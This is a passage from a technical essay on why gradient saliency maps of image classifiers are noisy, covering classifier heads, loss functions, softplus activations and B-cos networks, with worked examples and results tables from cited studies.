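The overlap score compares the boxes with the area covered by pixels at least half as bright as the brightest one. A grid breaks a bright region into separate dots, which cover little area even if they all lie inside the box. Smoothing joins the dots, so the overlap can double without the network's evidence moving closer to the disease. The share of contributions inside the boxes fell, and that measure doesn't depend on whether the dots are joined.

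For ConvNeXt-base, a newer convolutional network, the share on the same X-rays instead rose from 18.6% to 20.1% with BlurPool and 21.9% with ASAP. Overlap improved in every comparison on both of the study's datasets, but accuracy sometimes fell further. On the second dataset, which has 14 kinds of findings, ResNet50's mean average precision fell from 53.5% to about 48% with either method.

The obvious fix for the projection shortcut is to average each 2 by 2 patch before projecting. The gradient then reaches all four positions equally, and three such shortcuts in a row spread each value over an 8 by 8 square instead of leaving 63 of its 64 positions empty. The forward hook in *Smooth Deep Saliency* does this to the shortcuts, but it also changes the strided convolutions inside the blocks. There seems to be no published experiment that changes only the shortcuts, retrains the network and measures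 the input gradient.

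## What does the classifier head change?

The head of a standard ResNet sends the same gradient to every position of the last feature map. This matches the uniform gradient assumed in the tests for grid patterns, and it means the head can't create specks or grids by itself. But the head controls how the backbone's channels combine into one map, which can determine whether an object stands out from the noise. Other kinds of head can also send different gradients to neighbouring positions.

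### One gradient for every position

Suppose the last feature map has N channels with P by Q positions each, and let F̄ᵢ be the average of channel i. A ResNet head computes the logit of class k as

zₖ = Σ wᵢₖ F̄ᵢ + bₖ, over all channels i

A small increase in the value at one position raises the average by 1/PQ of that amount, so

∂zₖ / ∂Fᵢ(p, q) = wᵢₖ / PQ

The right-hand side depends on neither the position nor the image. In ResNet-50, the gradient at each of the 7 by 7 positions is the class's 2,048 weights divided by 49. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) make the same observation about networks with global average pooling. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over positions, which loses no information at this layer because the gradient is the same at every position.

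*Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) happens to confirm this. It compares Grad-CAM with XGrad-CAM, which gives more weight to the gradient at positions where a channel is more active. If the gradient is the same at every position, the two methods must agree. On ResNet-50, their scores were identical on both datasets. For example, when only the highlighted regions of bird photographs remained, the average drop in confidence was 46.38% for both methods. On VGG-16, whose head does not average over positions, the scores differed slightly (38.88% and 38.56%).

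By the chain rule, the input gradient is

∇zₖ = Σ wᵢₖ Gᵢ, with Gᵢ = ∇F̄ᵢ

Here the channel map Gᵢ is the gradient of channel i's average with respect to the pixels. Every class's saliency map is a weighted sum of the same channel maps. The backbone determines the channel maps, including any speckles and grids in them, and the head supplies the weights.

### Mixed signs can cancel the object

Take a row of four pixels with an object on the left two, and a backbone with two channels:

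G₁ = (5, 3, 1, −1)

G₂ = (3, 3, 1, 1)

Both channel maps contain the same signal, (4, 4, 0, 0), plus different noise. The head's weights decide what happens to each part:

| Channel weights | Saliency map before taking magnitudes | Share of brightness on the object |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (8, 6, 2, 0) | 88% |
| (1, −1) | (2, 0, 0, −2) | 50% |

With weights of opposite sign, the signal cancels and only noise remains. More generally, if every channel map is a common signal of size s plus independent noise of size σ, the weighted sum has a signal-to-noise ratio of

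(|Σ wᵢ| / √(Σ wᵢ²)) · s/σ

The first factor is about 45 when all 2,048 weights are equal, typically about 1 when their signs are random, and zero when half are 1 and half are −1.

Real channels respond to different features, so their maps share much less than this. Cancellation can also be useful. If all channels respond to any animal, their shared signal shows where the animal is, but only the differences between channels show why the network predicted "cat" rather than "dog".

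Ordinary training produces weights of both signs. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) derives the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class k as pₖ − tₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability and tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In a linear head, the slope with respect to the weight from channel i to class k is therefore (pₖ − tₖ)F̄ᵢ. The pₖ and the tₖ each sum to one over the classes, so these slopes sum to zero, and plain gradient descent never changes the sum of a channel's weights. That sum usually starts close to zero, so a channel that gains weight for some classes must lose it for others.

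### When the gradient differs by position

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a stack of fully connected layers with a nonlinearity, such as a ReLU, between them. If an MLP head takes the pooled features as input, its gradient is still the same at every position, because the head receives only each channel's average. But the channel weights now depend on which hidden units are on.

The two-unit network from the first example can serve as such a head if its inputs are two channel averages instead of two pixels. At (0.50, 0.49) its channel weights are (2, −1), and at (0.50, 0.51) they are (0, 5). With the channel maps above, the saliency map jumps from

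2G₁ − G₂ = (7, 3, 1, −3)

to

5G₂ = (15, 15, 5, 5)

When a ReLU in the head switches on or off, the whole saliency map changes, whereas a switch in an early convolutional layer affects only nearby pixels. Deeper MLP heads should therefore make maps less stable between similar images, much as extra ReLU layers in the backbone do. It's less clear that deeper heads make maps grainier, because the head only changes how the same channel maps are mixed.

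It also matters whether the head averages over positions before or after its MLP. Some heads run the same MLP at every position and then average the outputs. Two neighbouring positions with nearly identical features, (0.50, 0.49) and (0.50, 0.51), can then have gradients proportional to (2, −1) and (0, 5). For a linear head the order makes no difference, because averaging and then weighting gives the same result as weighting and then averaging.

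VGG networks do no averaging over the whole map. They flatten the last feature map into a list of 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 numbers, each with its own weights, so even a single linear layer can treat neighbouring positions differently. For one channel with four positions, the weights might be

```
 3 -1
-2  4
```

and these are also the gradient at the feature map. A pooled head with a weight of 4 would send back a gradient of 1 to each position. The total is the same, but the flattened head has turned a flat gradient into an uneven one. Neighbouring positions in this feature map lie 32 pixels apart in the image, so the unevenness alone would make the saliency map patchy rather than speckled.

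| Head | Same gradient at every position? | Does it depend on the image? |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, then linear layer | yes | no |
| Average pooling, then MLP | yes | yes |
| MLP at each position, then average pooling | no | yes |
| Flattening, then linear layer | no | no |
| Flattening, then MLP | no | yes |

### Why the gradient usually starts from the logit

All of this concerns the logit. One can rearrange the earlier formula for the gradient of a class's probability as

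∇p_c = p_c · Σ pₛ (∇z_c − ∇zₛ), over all other classes s

The map therefore shrinks when p_c is close to 1, because every pₛ is then close to zero, and also when p_c itself is close to zero.

Rescaling a map for display undoes this shrinkage, so it may not matter for a single image. But when one averages maps over several noisy copies of an image, the copies that make the network least certain dominate the average. Rounding errors can also spoil the map when the probability is very close to 1. Both problems are good reasons to use the logit.

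But the logit doesn't account for the other classes. A region that raises all class scores equally is bright in every logit map, even though it cancels in the formula above and has no effect on the prediction. Lerma and Lucas therefore generally favour probabilities, except for methods such as Grad-CAM that suffer from vanishing gradients. They also suggest the logarithm of the probability, which removes the factor p_c and so keeps the gradient from vanishing when p_c is near 0, but not when it is near 1.

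Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), offer a way to keep the comparison between classes without the shrinkage:

contrast map = ∇z_c − Σ αₛ ∇zₛ, with αₛ = pₛ / (1 − p_c)

This is the probability's gradient divided by p_c(1 − p_c). The weights αₛ sum to one, so the map shows what distinguishes the class from the most likely other classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a matching result for Grad-CAM.

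In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiments and found that the method still worked. On nine pretrained ImageNet networks, they changed pixels slightly in the direction each map gave. Following the logit's gradient mostly raised the logit, while following the contrast map raised the probability and the accuracy. They also tested bird photographs for which the network had a plausible second choice, with an average probability of 0.29 relative to the first. When they blurred everything except the regions that Grad-CAM marked as favouring the second choice, its relative probability rose to 0.46 when Grad-CAM used logits and to 0.76 when it used the contrast.

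This shows that contrast maps better explain the choice between classes, but not that they are cleaner. The difference between two logit gradients is also a weighted sum of channel maps, with weights wᵢ_c − wᵢₛ. The subtraction may cancel noise that both classes share, or the object itself. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods localised better with logits than with probabilities, so the contrast does not always reduce attribution outside the relevant region.

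### The same classifier can have different maps

The softmax depends only on differences between logits. Adding the same number to all of them changes no probability, and that number may depend on the image. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, draw the consequence for saliency maps. For any function g of the image,

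z̃ₖ(x) = zₖ(x) + g(x) for every class k

gives the same probabilities and the same cross-entropy loss as the original logits, but every logit gradient changes by ∇g. One could choose g to put almost any pattern into the map.

In a linear head, adding the same vector v to the weights of every class has this effect. Take the two channel maps from before, with weights (1, 1) for class A and (1, 0) for class B, and let v be (0, −2):

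| | Original head | Shifted head |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of class A | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Weights of class B | (1, 0) | (1, −2) |
| Map of class A | (8, 6, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 0, −2) |
| Map of class B | (5, 3, 1, −1) | (−1, −3, −1, −3) |
| Map of A minus map of B | (3, 3, 1, 1) | (3, 3, 1, 1) |

The clean and noisy maps from the cancellation example can therefore come from two heads that make the same predictions on every image and have the same contrast maps. Oh and Noh describe the special case in which only one channel's weights shift. A positive shift brightens the map wherever that channel is active, and a large enough negative shift makes evidence for the class look like evidence against it.

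Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) showed in *How to Probe* that the effect can be large on a real backbone. Two heads that were equivalent in this sense had localisation scores of 65.7% and 11.9%, while a map of uniform brightness scores about 11% on a 3 by 3 grid. The second head's maps were nearly useless, but a user could not have detected this from a change in accuracy.

Such a shift is likely to be small under plain gradient descent, which never changes the sum of the weights over classes and so leaves their average at its random starting value. With K classes, this average is about 1/√K times as large as a single starting weight, or roughly a third for ten classes and 3% for a thousand. Weight decay shrinks all weights during training, so it makes the average smaller still. The Adam optimiser rescales each weight's update separately, so it can let the sum drift.

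The reproduction by Eriksson and colleagues gives indirect evidence that the shift is small. They also subtracted the average Grad-CAM map of the other classes from each class's map, and the result looked almost the same as the original. They attribute this to each other class's tiny weight in the average. But the subtraction would still have removed a strong map shared by all classes, because the tiny weights add up. The gap between 65.7% and 11.9% probably shows how much heads can differ under cross-entropy, rather than how much ordinary heads do.

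A small shift could still contribute to the differences between training runs. Woerl and colleagues measured their signal-to-noise ratios on logit gradients in networks with ten classes. If each copy kept a different random shift, that shift added to the measured noise even though it didn't affect any prediction. Subtracting each copy's mean map over all classes before comparing the copies would remove the shift.

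Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit gradients show objects at all if cross-entropy allows any pattern. They read the exponential of a logit as an unnormalised probability density over images of that class. The logit gradient then points toward images that are more typical of the class, and it shows recognisable structure to the extent that this implicit density resembles the real one. They tested this on CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer ResNet, using a training penalty that pulls the two densities together. The gradients became more structured, and a penalty with the opposite effect made them less structured. The first penalty also lowered accuracy, from 78.0% to 72.2% in the main experiment.

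### Binary cross-entropy fixes the shift

One can remove the freedom to shift by changing the loss. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It passes each logit through a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and for an image of class c the loss is

−log σ(z_c) − Σ log(1 − σ(zₛ)), over all other classes s

Suppose that two heads give an image of class A the logits (4, 2) and (1, −1) for classes A and B. Both heads give class A a softmax probability of 0.88, so the ordinary loss is 0.13 for each. The binary loss is 2.15 for the first head and 0.63 for the second, because the first head also gives class B a positive logit. Training with the binary loss therefore constrains the common level of the logits as well as the difference between them.

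Gairola and colleagues tested this on frozen backbones, training only the head. This design is unusually clean for the question of what heads do, because the channel maps stay exactly the same. DINO and MoCo v2 are backbones that learned from images without labels, while CLIP learned by matching images with their captions. For the maps, they used several methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the class score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, according to how much each contributed. The localisation scores for relevance propagation rose steeply:

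| Backbone | Softmax cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |

The likely reason is that the grid pointing game places objects of other classes next to the right one. Under softmax cross-entropy, a picture of a cat can raise the "dog" logit as long as it raises the "cat" logit more, so the dog map can have positive values on the cat. Binary cross-entropy penalises a high "dog" logit on a cat picture, which pushes those values down. The improvement is in class specificity. The score doesn't measure pixel-to-pixel roughness, since a grainy map can still keep all its positive attribution in the right cell.

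If this explanation is right, binary cross-entropy should help less on ordinary photographs with one main object. The experiments by Oh and Noh fit that prediction. They left a trained network and its softmax head unchanged, copied the head's architecture into a second branch, and trained this branch with a class-balanced binary loss. The softmax head still makes the prediction, while the sigmoid branch supplies the map. They then drew a box around the bright region and counted how often it matched the true box on ImageNet, given the correct class:

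| Network | CAM, softmax head | CAM, sigmoid branch | Grad-CAM, softmax head | Grad-CAM, sigmoid branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 59.5% | 59.6% | 49.0% | 59.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 60.8% | 62.7% | 55.3% | 53.6% |
| InceptionV3 | 57.7% | 60.1% | 46.4% | 45.2% |

Class activation mapping (CAM) weights the last feature map by the class weights of a linear head. It improved by at most 2.4 points. Grad-CAM gained ten points on VGG-16 but lost one or two points on the other networks.

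Their tests of faithfulness gave larger effects. On photographs of car models, the average drop in confidence for CAM on ResNet-50 fell from 48.9% to 3.8% with the sigmoid branch. However, the method also sets negative channel weights to zero, so the comparison changes two things. Without negative weights, channels can no longer cancel each other, and the map may cover more of the image. Keeping more of the image visible would reduce the drop in confidence even if the map were no better at finding the evidence.

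### The plain gradient benefits least

Relevance propagation and Grad-CAM both smooth or restrict the signal that comes back from the backbone. Among the methods Gairola and colleagues tried, Input × Gradient is the closest to an ordinary saliency map. It multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. It did not improve consistently on conventional backbones. With a supervised ResNet-50, its localisation score rose from 10% to 18%, still far below the scores for relevance propagation.

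This is what we would expect if most of the plain gradient's problems arise in the backbone. A better head changes the weights of the channel maps, but if every map has strong noise of its own, no choice of weights can remove all of it. Shattered gradients are one possible source of this noise.

Gairola and colleagues also report the entropy of the maps, which is high when attribution is spread evenly over many pixels and low when a few pixels hold most of it. For Input × Gradient on a conventional ResNet-50, the head changed the entropy by at most 0.04. Entropy is the study's closest measure of noise, but it depends only on the values in a map and not on their arrangement. Shuffling the pixels of a smooth map would make it look like static without changing its entropy.

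### Deeper heads help only in some cases

A linear head can distinguish classes only by a weighted sum of features. A deeper head can recombine the features first, which may give it better evidence for a class that the backbone never learned to separate. Gairola and colleagues tested this with heads made of either conventional or B-cos layers.

For an input vector x and a weight vector w of length one, a B-cos unit computes

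output = |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1) · (w · x)

where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the two. With B = 1 this is an ordinary linear unit. With B = 2, an input of length 2 that points exactly along w gives an output of 2. If the same input is at 60 degrees to w, the linear part falls to 1 and the extra factor halves it again, to 0.5. A unit can therefore reach a high output only by aligning its weights with the inputs, which encourages weights that resemble the features they detect.

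The formula also affects the stability of the gradient. For B = 2, differentiating gives

∇output = 2|cos(x, w)| · w − cos(x, w) · |cos(x, w)| · x/‖x‖

When the input crosses the hyperplane perpendicular to w, the cosine and the gradient both pass through zero, whereas a ReLU's gradient jumps from zero to w. A B-cos head should therefore avoid the sudden changes in channel weights seen with the two-unit ReLU head, although there seems to be no published test of this for heads alone. Whole B-cos networks apply the same principle to the backbone.

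Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a blank baseline image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. Its localisation improved with three-layer B-cos heads. On the DINO backbone, its score rose from 70% with a single layer to 89% with three.

Conventional MLP heads did not show the same benefit. On ImageNet, the main text of *How to Probe* reports a consistent decrease in localisation, but its appendix reports only several drops and no consistent improvement. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with several objects, deeper conventional heads did better, but Gairola and colleagues used the energy pointing game instead of the grid. Since both the dataset and the score changed, it's unclear which explains the different outcome.

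These heads also ran at every position before the average pooling. An MLP head applied this way can produce different gradients at neighbouring positions, which an MLP on pooled features cannot do. The drops on ImageNet may therefore come from the head's placement before the pooling rather than from its depth. Comparing heads placed before and after the pooling on the same backbone would separate these explanations without retraining the backbone.

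A deeper head also makes a good score harder to interpret. The essay *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* argues that the more a probe can compute by itself, the less a positive result reveals about the model beneath it. This is a problem if the aim is to find out what the backbone has learned, because a three-layer head may have constructed the relevant feature itself. The problem doesn't arise for a saliency map of the whole classifier, which includes the head.

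### Head depth and pixel noise

No published experiment seems to have measured total variation, expected frequency or the training-run ratio while changing only the depth of the head. Woerl and colleagues kept the same linear classifier when they varied network depth, and their VGG19 and ResNets differ in much more than their heads. The claim that larger heads make saliency maps noisier is therefore untested for three of the four kinds of noise. For the fourth, attribution outside the object, the results depend on the layers, the loss and the score.

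There also seems to be no direct test of whether several heads on one backbone give a cleaner map than one. For linear heads on pooled features, algebra answers part of the question. The average of the maps from M heads is

(1/M) Σ ∇zₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ = Σ w̄ᵢₖ Gᵢ

where w̄ᵢₖ is a channel's average weight over the heads. This is exactly the map of a single linear head with the averaged weights. Averaging can remove differences between heads that come from their random starting weights, but it leaves the noise in the channel maps as it was. With MLP heads, averaging has a further effect, because each hidden unit then contributes only 1/M of its former share, and a unit that switches on or off changes the map by correspondingly less.

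## Which design changes make gradients smoother, and what do they cost?

A head can only reweight the channel maps it gets from the backbone, so a less grainy gradient has to come from the backbone. Replacing the ReLUs with a smooth activation function is the best-tested change, and it roughly halved the gradient's expected frequency in small convolutional networks. Smooth activations can also make the gradient more stable between nearby images, but there is little evidence that they make independently trained networks produce similar gradients. Networks built from B-cos layers have much clearer maps and usually lose little accuracy, but those maps don't show the plain gradient.

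### A gradual switch instead of a kink

The usual smooth substitute for a ReLU is softplus:

SoftPlus(x; β) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βx))

The slope of softplus is the sigmoid σ(βx), which rises gradually from 0 to 1, whereas the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. As β grows, the rise gets steeper and softplus approaches a ReLU.

In the two-pixel network, raising the second pixel by 0.02 made the gradient jump from (2, −1) to (0, 5). With softplus units and β = 0.9, the same change moves the gradient only from (0.24, 2.35) to (0.20, 2.43). Both hidden units now pass on part of the gradient at both images, and the small step barely changes the size of that part.

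How smooth the unit is in practice also depends on the size of its inputs, because

SoftPlus(cx; β) = c · SoftPlus(x; cβ)

Multiplying a unit's input by ten makes the unit switch as sharply as multiplying β by ten would. Training can therefore undo the smoothing by increasing the network's weights, unless something in the training limits them.

### From sharp functions to grainy maps

The two-pixel example concerns stability between images, but Mehrpanah and colleagues make a claim about graininess within a single map. A network's function has high frequencies if its output changes abruptly as pixel values change, and a saliency map has high spatial frequencies if it changes abruptly from one pixel to the next. According to their theorem, high frequencies in the function lead to high spatial frequencies in the map when neighbouring pixels in the image have similar values.

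*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, points out that a feature can have a high frequency for the model without having a high spatial frequency, although fine spatial detail was more likely to be high-frequency for the model too.

The proof uses kernel theory, which describes a very wide trained network as a weighted sum of similarities to its training images:

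f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

For ReLU networks, the similarity function k resembles the Laplace kernel e^(−|d|), which has a sharp peak where the difference d between two inputs is zero. Smoother activations give k a rounder peak, like that of the Gaussian kernel e^(−d²).

Now take one row of pixels in the image and the same row in a training image, and let d be the difference in brightness at each pixel. If one row starts out darker and ends up brighter than the other, d passes through zero somewhere along the way. The slope of the kernel at each pixel gives the gradient there:

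| Difference d at four neighbouring pixels | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the Laplace kernel | 0.74 | 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.74 |
| Slope of the Gaussian kernel | 0.55 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.55 |

The sharp peak of the Laplace kernel becomes a sharp edge in the map. This step of the proof also requires neighbouring pixels to be correlated. If they were unrelated, d would change abruptly from one pixel to the next, and the map would be grainy with either kernel. Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption excludes sharp edges in the image itself.

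A weaker point is that the proof applies the kernel to one pixel at a time. In their usual form, both kernels depend on the distance r between whole images, and the gradient of one term is then

∇k = k′(r) · (x − xᵢ) / r

Each training image contributes its difference from the image being explained, and the kernel changes only how much weight that difference gets. The theorem therefore motivates the experiment better than it explains the results.

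### Halving the expected frequency

For the experiment, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks with three to five layers on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette. They left out skip connections and batch normalisation, varied only the β of the softplus units, and repeated each setting with ten random seeds. On all four datasets, the expected frequency of the gradient rose with β on average. (An appendix describes larger values of β as smoother, but the formula and the main results both show the opposite.)

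They also compared the plain gradient with methods that clean up the map afterwards. These are the expected frequencies on Imagenette, averaged over 1,000 images and scaled by 10⁴:

| Method | ReLU network | Softplus network, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | .390 | .202 |
| SmoothGrad | .286 | .196 |
| Guided Backpropagation | .300 | .202 |
| Grad-CAM | .293 | .177 |

Replacing ReLU with softplus lowered the expected frequency of the plain gradient by 48%, more than any clean-up method did in the ReLU network. The softplus map is also still the exact gradient of its network. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, lowered the expected frequency by 27% in the ReLU network but by only 3% in the softplus network, whose gradient had little fine detail left to average away.

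The size of the improvement may partly depend on the decision to replace pixel values with ranks. Ranking spreads the values out evenly, so faint background specks count as much as differences between the brightest pixels. Many of these specks would be too dark to see in an ordinary saliency map.

### The accuracy cap

Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training once a network reached a validation accuracy of 60% on Imagenette, 70% on CIFAR-10 or 80% on Fashion-MNIST. ReLU networks usually learn faster than softplus networks, partly because researchers have worked out good starting weights for them. Without this cutoff, the comparison would have mixed the effect of smoothness with the effect of better training.

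The cap also hides a loss of accuracy in smoother networks. When they removed it and trained for about 200 epochs on Imagenette, smoother networks had lower validation accuracy, a drop they plot but don't quantify. The gradients of sharper networks still had more high-frequency power, but the trend was less clear.

Neither comparison shows how much of the 48% comes from smoothness alone. The ReLU networks matched for accuracy may have had less training, which could affect their gradients in other ways, and those matched for training time differ in accuracy from the softplus networks. An accuracy of 60% is also low for Imagenette, where the 18-layer ResNets in the 2023 study by Woerl and colleagues reached 87% to 89%. It is unknown whether softplus would halve the expected frequency in a classifier that accurate.

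Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the network's limited ability to learn high-frequency information. Accuracy may also be lower because softplus is harder to train, for a reason given in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022). For an input of zero, one softplus unit returns ln(2)/β, and n units in a row return ln(n + 1)/β. With β = 0.9 and five layers, this offset is about 2, and the networks had no batch normalisation to remove it. Subtracting ln(2)/β from every unit's output avoids the problem.

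Srinivas and colleagues also trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with ordinary softplus units and a penalty on large weights. It reached 77.44% accuracy, compared with 77.42% for a network whose softplus was sharp enough to act like a ReLU. Smooth activations therefore don't have to reduce accuracy, at least in a network with batch normalisation.

### Batch normalisation makes maps grainier

In a separate ablation on Imagenette, Mehrpanah and colleagues used slightly deeper networks and switched skip connections and batch normalisation on and off. Skip connections added a little high-frequency power to the gradient, while batch normalisation added a lot. A softplus with β = 1 lowered the expected frequency in every combination. They present these results as plots, so readers can rank the effects but not compare them precisely with the 48%.

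They note that the result for batch normalisation agrees with earlier work in which normalisation helped networks learn fine detail. Batch normalisation also keeps many ReLUs near their switching point, which may add to the effect. This study did not directly test either explanation.

Removing batch normalisation is not an obvious remedy, because the smoother map might then change more from one image to the next.

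Other changes mattered less. Depth had little effect, and the learning rate altered the shape of the spectrum but not its high-frequency end. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images made almost no difference, so it is not a substitute for a smooth activation. The effect of softplus appeared at input sizes from 46 by 46 to 224 by 224 pixels.

### Smooth maps can still differ between runs

The 2023 result for softplus looks much less promising. The softplus VGG19 networks that Woerl and colleagues trained on Imagenette had a training-run ratio of only 0.585.

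They did not train a ReLU version of VGG19 on the same dataset, so we can't tell from this result whether softplus helped. A comparison with CIFAR-10 weakly suggests that it did. VGG19's ratio rose by 34% from CIFAR-10, where it used ReLUs, to Imagenette, where it used softplus. The ratios of the two ResNets, which kept their activation function, rose by 6% and 2%. But VGG19 could have benefited more from the larger images for some other reason.

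The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. A smooth activation limits how sharply a network's output can bend, but many smooth functions classify the training images equally well. No later study seems to have measured both expected frequency and the training-run ratio in networks that differ only in their activation. Wider layers did raise the ratio in small networks, so adding width may reduce this kind of noise more than smoothing the activation does.

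### Transformers have smoother gradients than ResNets

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector with one linear layer. Attention layers then mix information between the vectors. ViT-B16, a common version, uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured an expected gradient frequency of .222 for a pretrained ViT-B16 on ImageNet, about 16% lower than the .263 they measured for a pretrained ResNet50.

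In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) found a difference in the same direction with another measure, the high-frequency ratio of the input gradient, which was 0.37 for ViT-B/16 and 0.55 for ResNet50.

The activation function is one possible cause, since the ResNet uses ReLUs and the transformer uses GELU, a smooth function. To test this, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained ViT-B16 from scratch on Imagenette, once with each activation. The expected frequency was 0.239 with ReLU and 0.248 with GELU, but according to the theory it should have been higher with ReLU.

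They suggest that transformers correspond to a different kernel from the one in their proof. The gap is also only 4%, and without results from several training runs, it could be chance. Either way, the experiment does not support the idea that GELU makes the transformer's gradient smoother.

The remaining possible causes include the ResNet's batch normalisation and repeated downsampling. The transformer's first layer could also matter. Within each patch, the gradient is a weighted sum of that layer's filters, so smooth filters would make the gradient smooth there. Comparing pretrained models can't separate these causes because the models differ in too many ways.

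### Networks built from B-cos layers

Softplus makes each unit switch more gradually. B-cos layers instead change which weights a network learns. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replaced every convolutional and fully connected layer of standard image classifiers with B-cos layers. As in the chest X-ray networks, the weights of all the layers, scaled by their alignment with the input, combine into one effective matrix W(x) for each image:

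f(x) = W(x) · x

The B-cos map shows the row of W(x) that belongs to the chosen class, or that row multiplied by the pixel values.

In a ReLU network without bias terms, this row is the same as the input gradient, because a tiny step in the image leaves the pattern of active units unchanged. In a B-cos network, even a tiny step changes the scaling, and the gradient includes that change. For example, a unit with B = 2 and weights (1, 0) might receive the input (0.50, 0.87), which is at 60 degrees to the weights. Its effective weights are then (0.5, 0), but its gradient is (0.88, −0.22). The dot product of either one with the input is the unit's output, 0.25, but the second pixel has a weight of zero in the first and a negative weight in the second.

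### Why alignment cleans up the effective weights

Suppose an object brightens the first of two neighbouring pixels by 1, while the lighting brightens both by an unpredictable amount. A linear unit can detect the object with weights proportional to (1, −1), which cancel the lighting. These weights have opposite signs, and a saliency map full of such pairs looks like static.

A B-cos unit gets a much weaker output from these weights. If the lighting adds 1 to both pixels, the input is (2, 1):

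| Weights of length one | Linear output with object | B-cos output with object, B = 2 | B-cos output without object |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, −0.71) | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2.00 | 1.79 | 0.71 |

B-cos weights always have length one, so the unit cannot make them larger to compensate for poor alignment. Böhle and colleagues train with binary cross-entropy, which decreases as the logit for the correct class grows. Training therefore favours the weights (1, 0), which point to the pixel that the object brightens, but a unit with these weights also responds to lighting alone.

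The same pressure acts on every layer, so W(x) should come to resemble image patterns that count towards the class. To test this, Böhle and colleagues trained one nine-layer architecture on CIFAR-10 with different values of B. Higher values gave clearer maps and better localisation. Because the architecture stayed the same, this is the best evidence that alignment causes the improvement. Accuracy was 93.5% at B = 1, where the units are linear apart from a maximum over pairs, then 93.8% at B = 1.25, 93.2% at B = 2 and 92.4% at B = 2.5.

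### Accuracy and localisation on ImageNet

The 2022 networks had no batch normalisation. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, added normalisation layers without bias terms and extended the method to transformers. They compared the B-cos maps with Integrated Gradients maps of the conventional networks in the grid pointing game:

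| Network | B-cos accuracy | Change from conventional network | Localisation, B-cos map | Localisation, conventional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 90 epochs | 75.9% | −0.2 points | 90.2% | 26.9% |
| ResNet-50, 600 epochs | 79.5% | −1.4 points | 86.2% | 27.6% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, 600 epochs | 77.5% | −5.0 points | 69.6% | 23.1% |
| ViT-B | 74.4% | −0.9 points | 74.6% | 42.1% |
| ViT-B with four convolutions first | 77.1% | +0.3 points | 86.5% | 42.0% |

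A map of uniform brightness would score 11% for the convolutional networks and 25% for the transformers, which they tested on smaller grids.

The loss in accuracy varies widely. The smallest transformer lost 10.3 points, and ConvNeXt's large drop may be due to a training recipe tuned for the conventional version. Part of the loss comes from removing the bias terms. A conventional ResNet-50 without them was 2.4 points less accurate than the B-cos version.

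The plain gradient probably benefits less than the B-cos map. With Integrated Gradients, which averages ordinary gradients, localisation on ResNet-50 rose from 26.9% in the conventional network to 57.5% in the B-cos network. The effective weights of the same B-cos network reached 90.2%.

These scores are also a poor measure of graininess, because Böhle and colleagues smoothed the maps with a 15 by 15 filter before scoring them. Their colour pictures leave out every pixel with a negative contribution, which makes them look cleaner than the full map, but the pictures for ResNets still contain the grid that downsampling leaves. None of the B-cos papers seems to report expected frequency or the training-run ratio.

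Some B-cos networks also attribute their outputs to the wrong parts of the image. An 18-layer ResNet used the edges of the image to raise the logits of all classes, then used the object to lower the logits of the wrong classes. Binary cross-entropy did not prevent this. Böhle and colleagues fixed it by changing the training target for each wrong class from 0 to 1/C, where C is the number of classes, so that training no longer required strong evidence against the wrong classes.

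B-cos layers also take longer to compute, increasing training and inference time by up to 60% in the 2022 experiments. However, B-cos networks no longer need to be trained from scratch. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converted pretrained networks using a fraction of the usual training compute. The converted networks were about as interpretable as B-cos networks trained from scratch, and often more accurate.

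### When the training objective does part of the work

Low-curvature networks combine smooth activations with penalties during training. Srinivas and colleagues define the curvature of a function f at an image as

C = ‖∇²f‖ / ‖∇f‖

where ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives. For a small step of length s, the relative change in the gradient is at most about s · C. Their networks learn the β of each softplus unit and pay a penalty for large values. The design also limits the weights and the scaling in batch normalisation, so the network can't undo the smoothing by enlarging the values that reach the softplus units.

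These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100:

| Training | Average curvature | Accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 270.9 | 77.42% | 100 |
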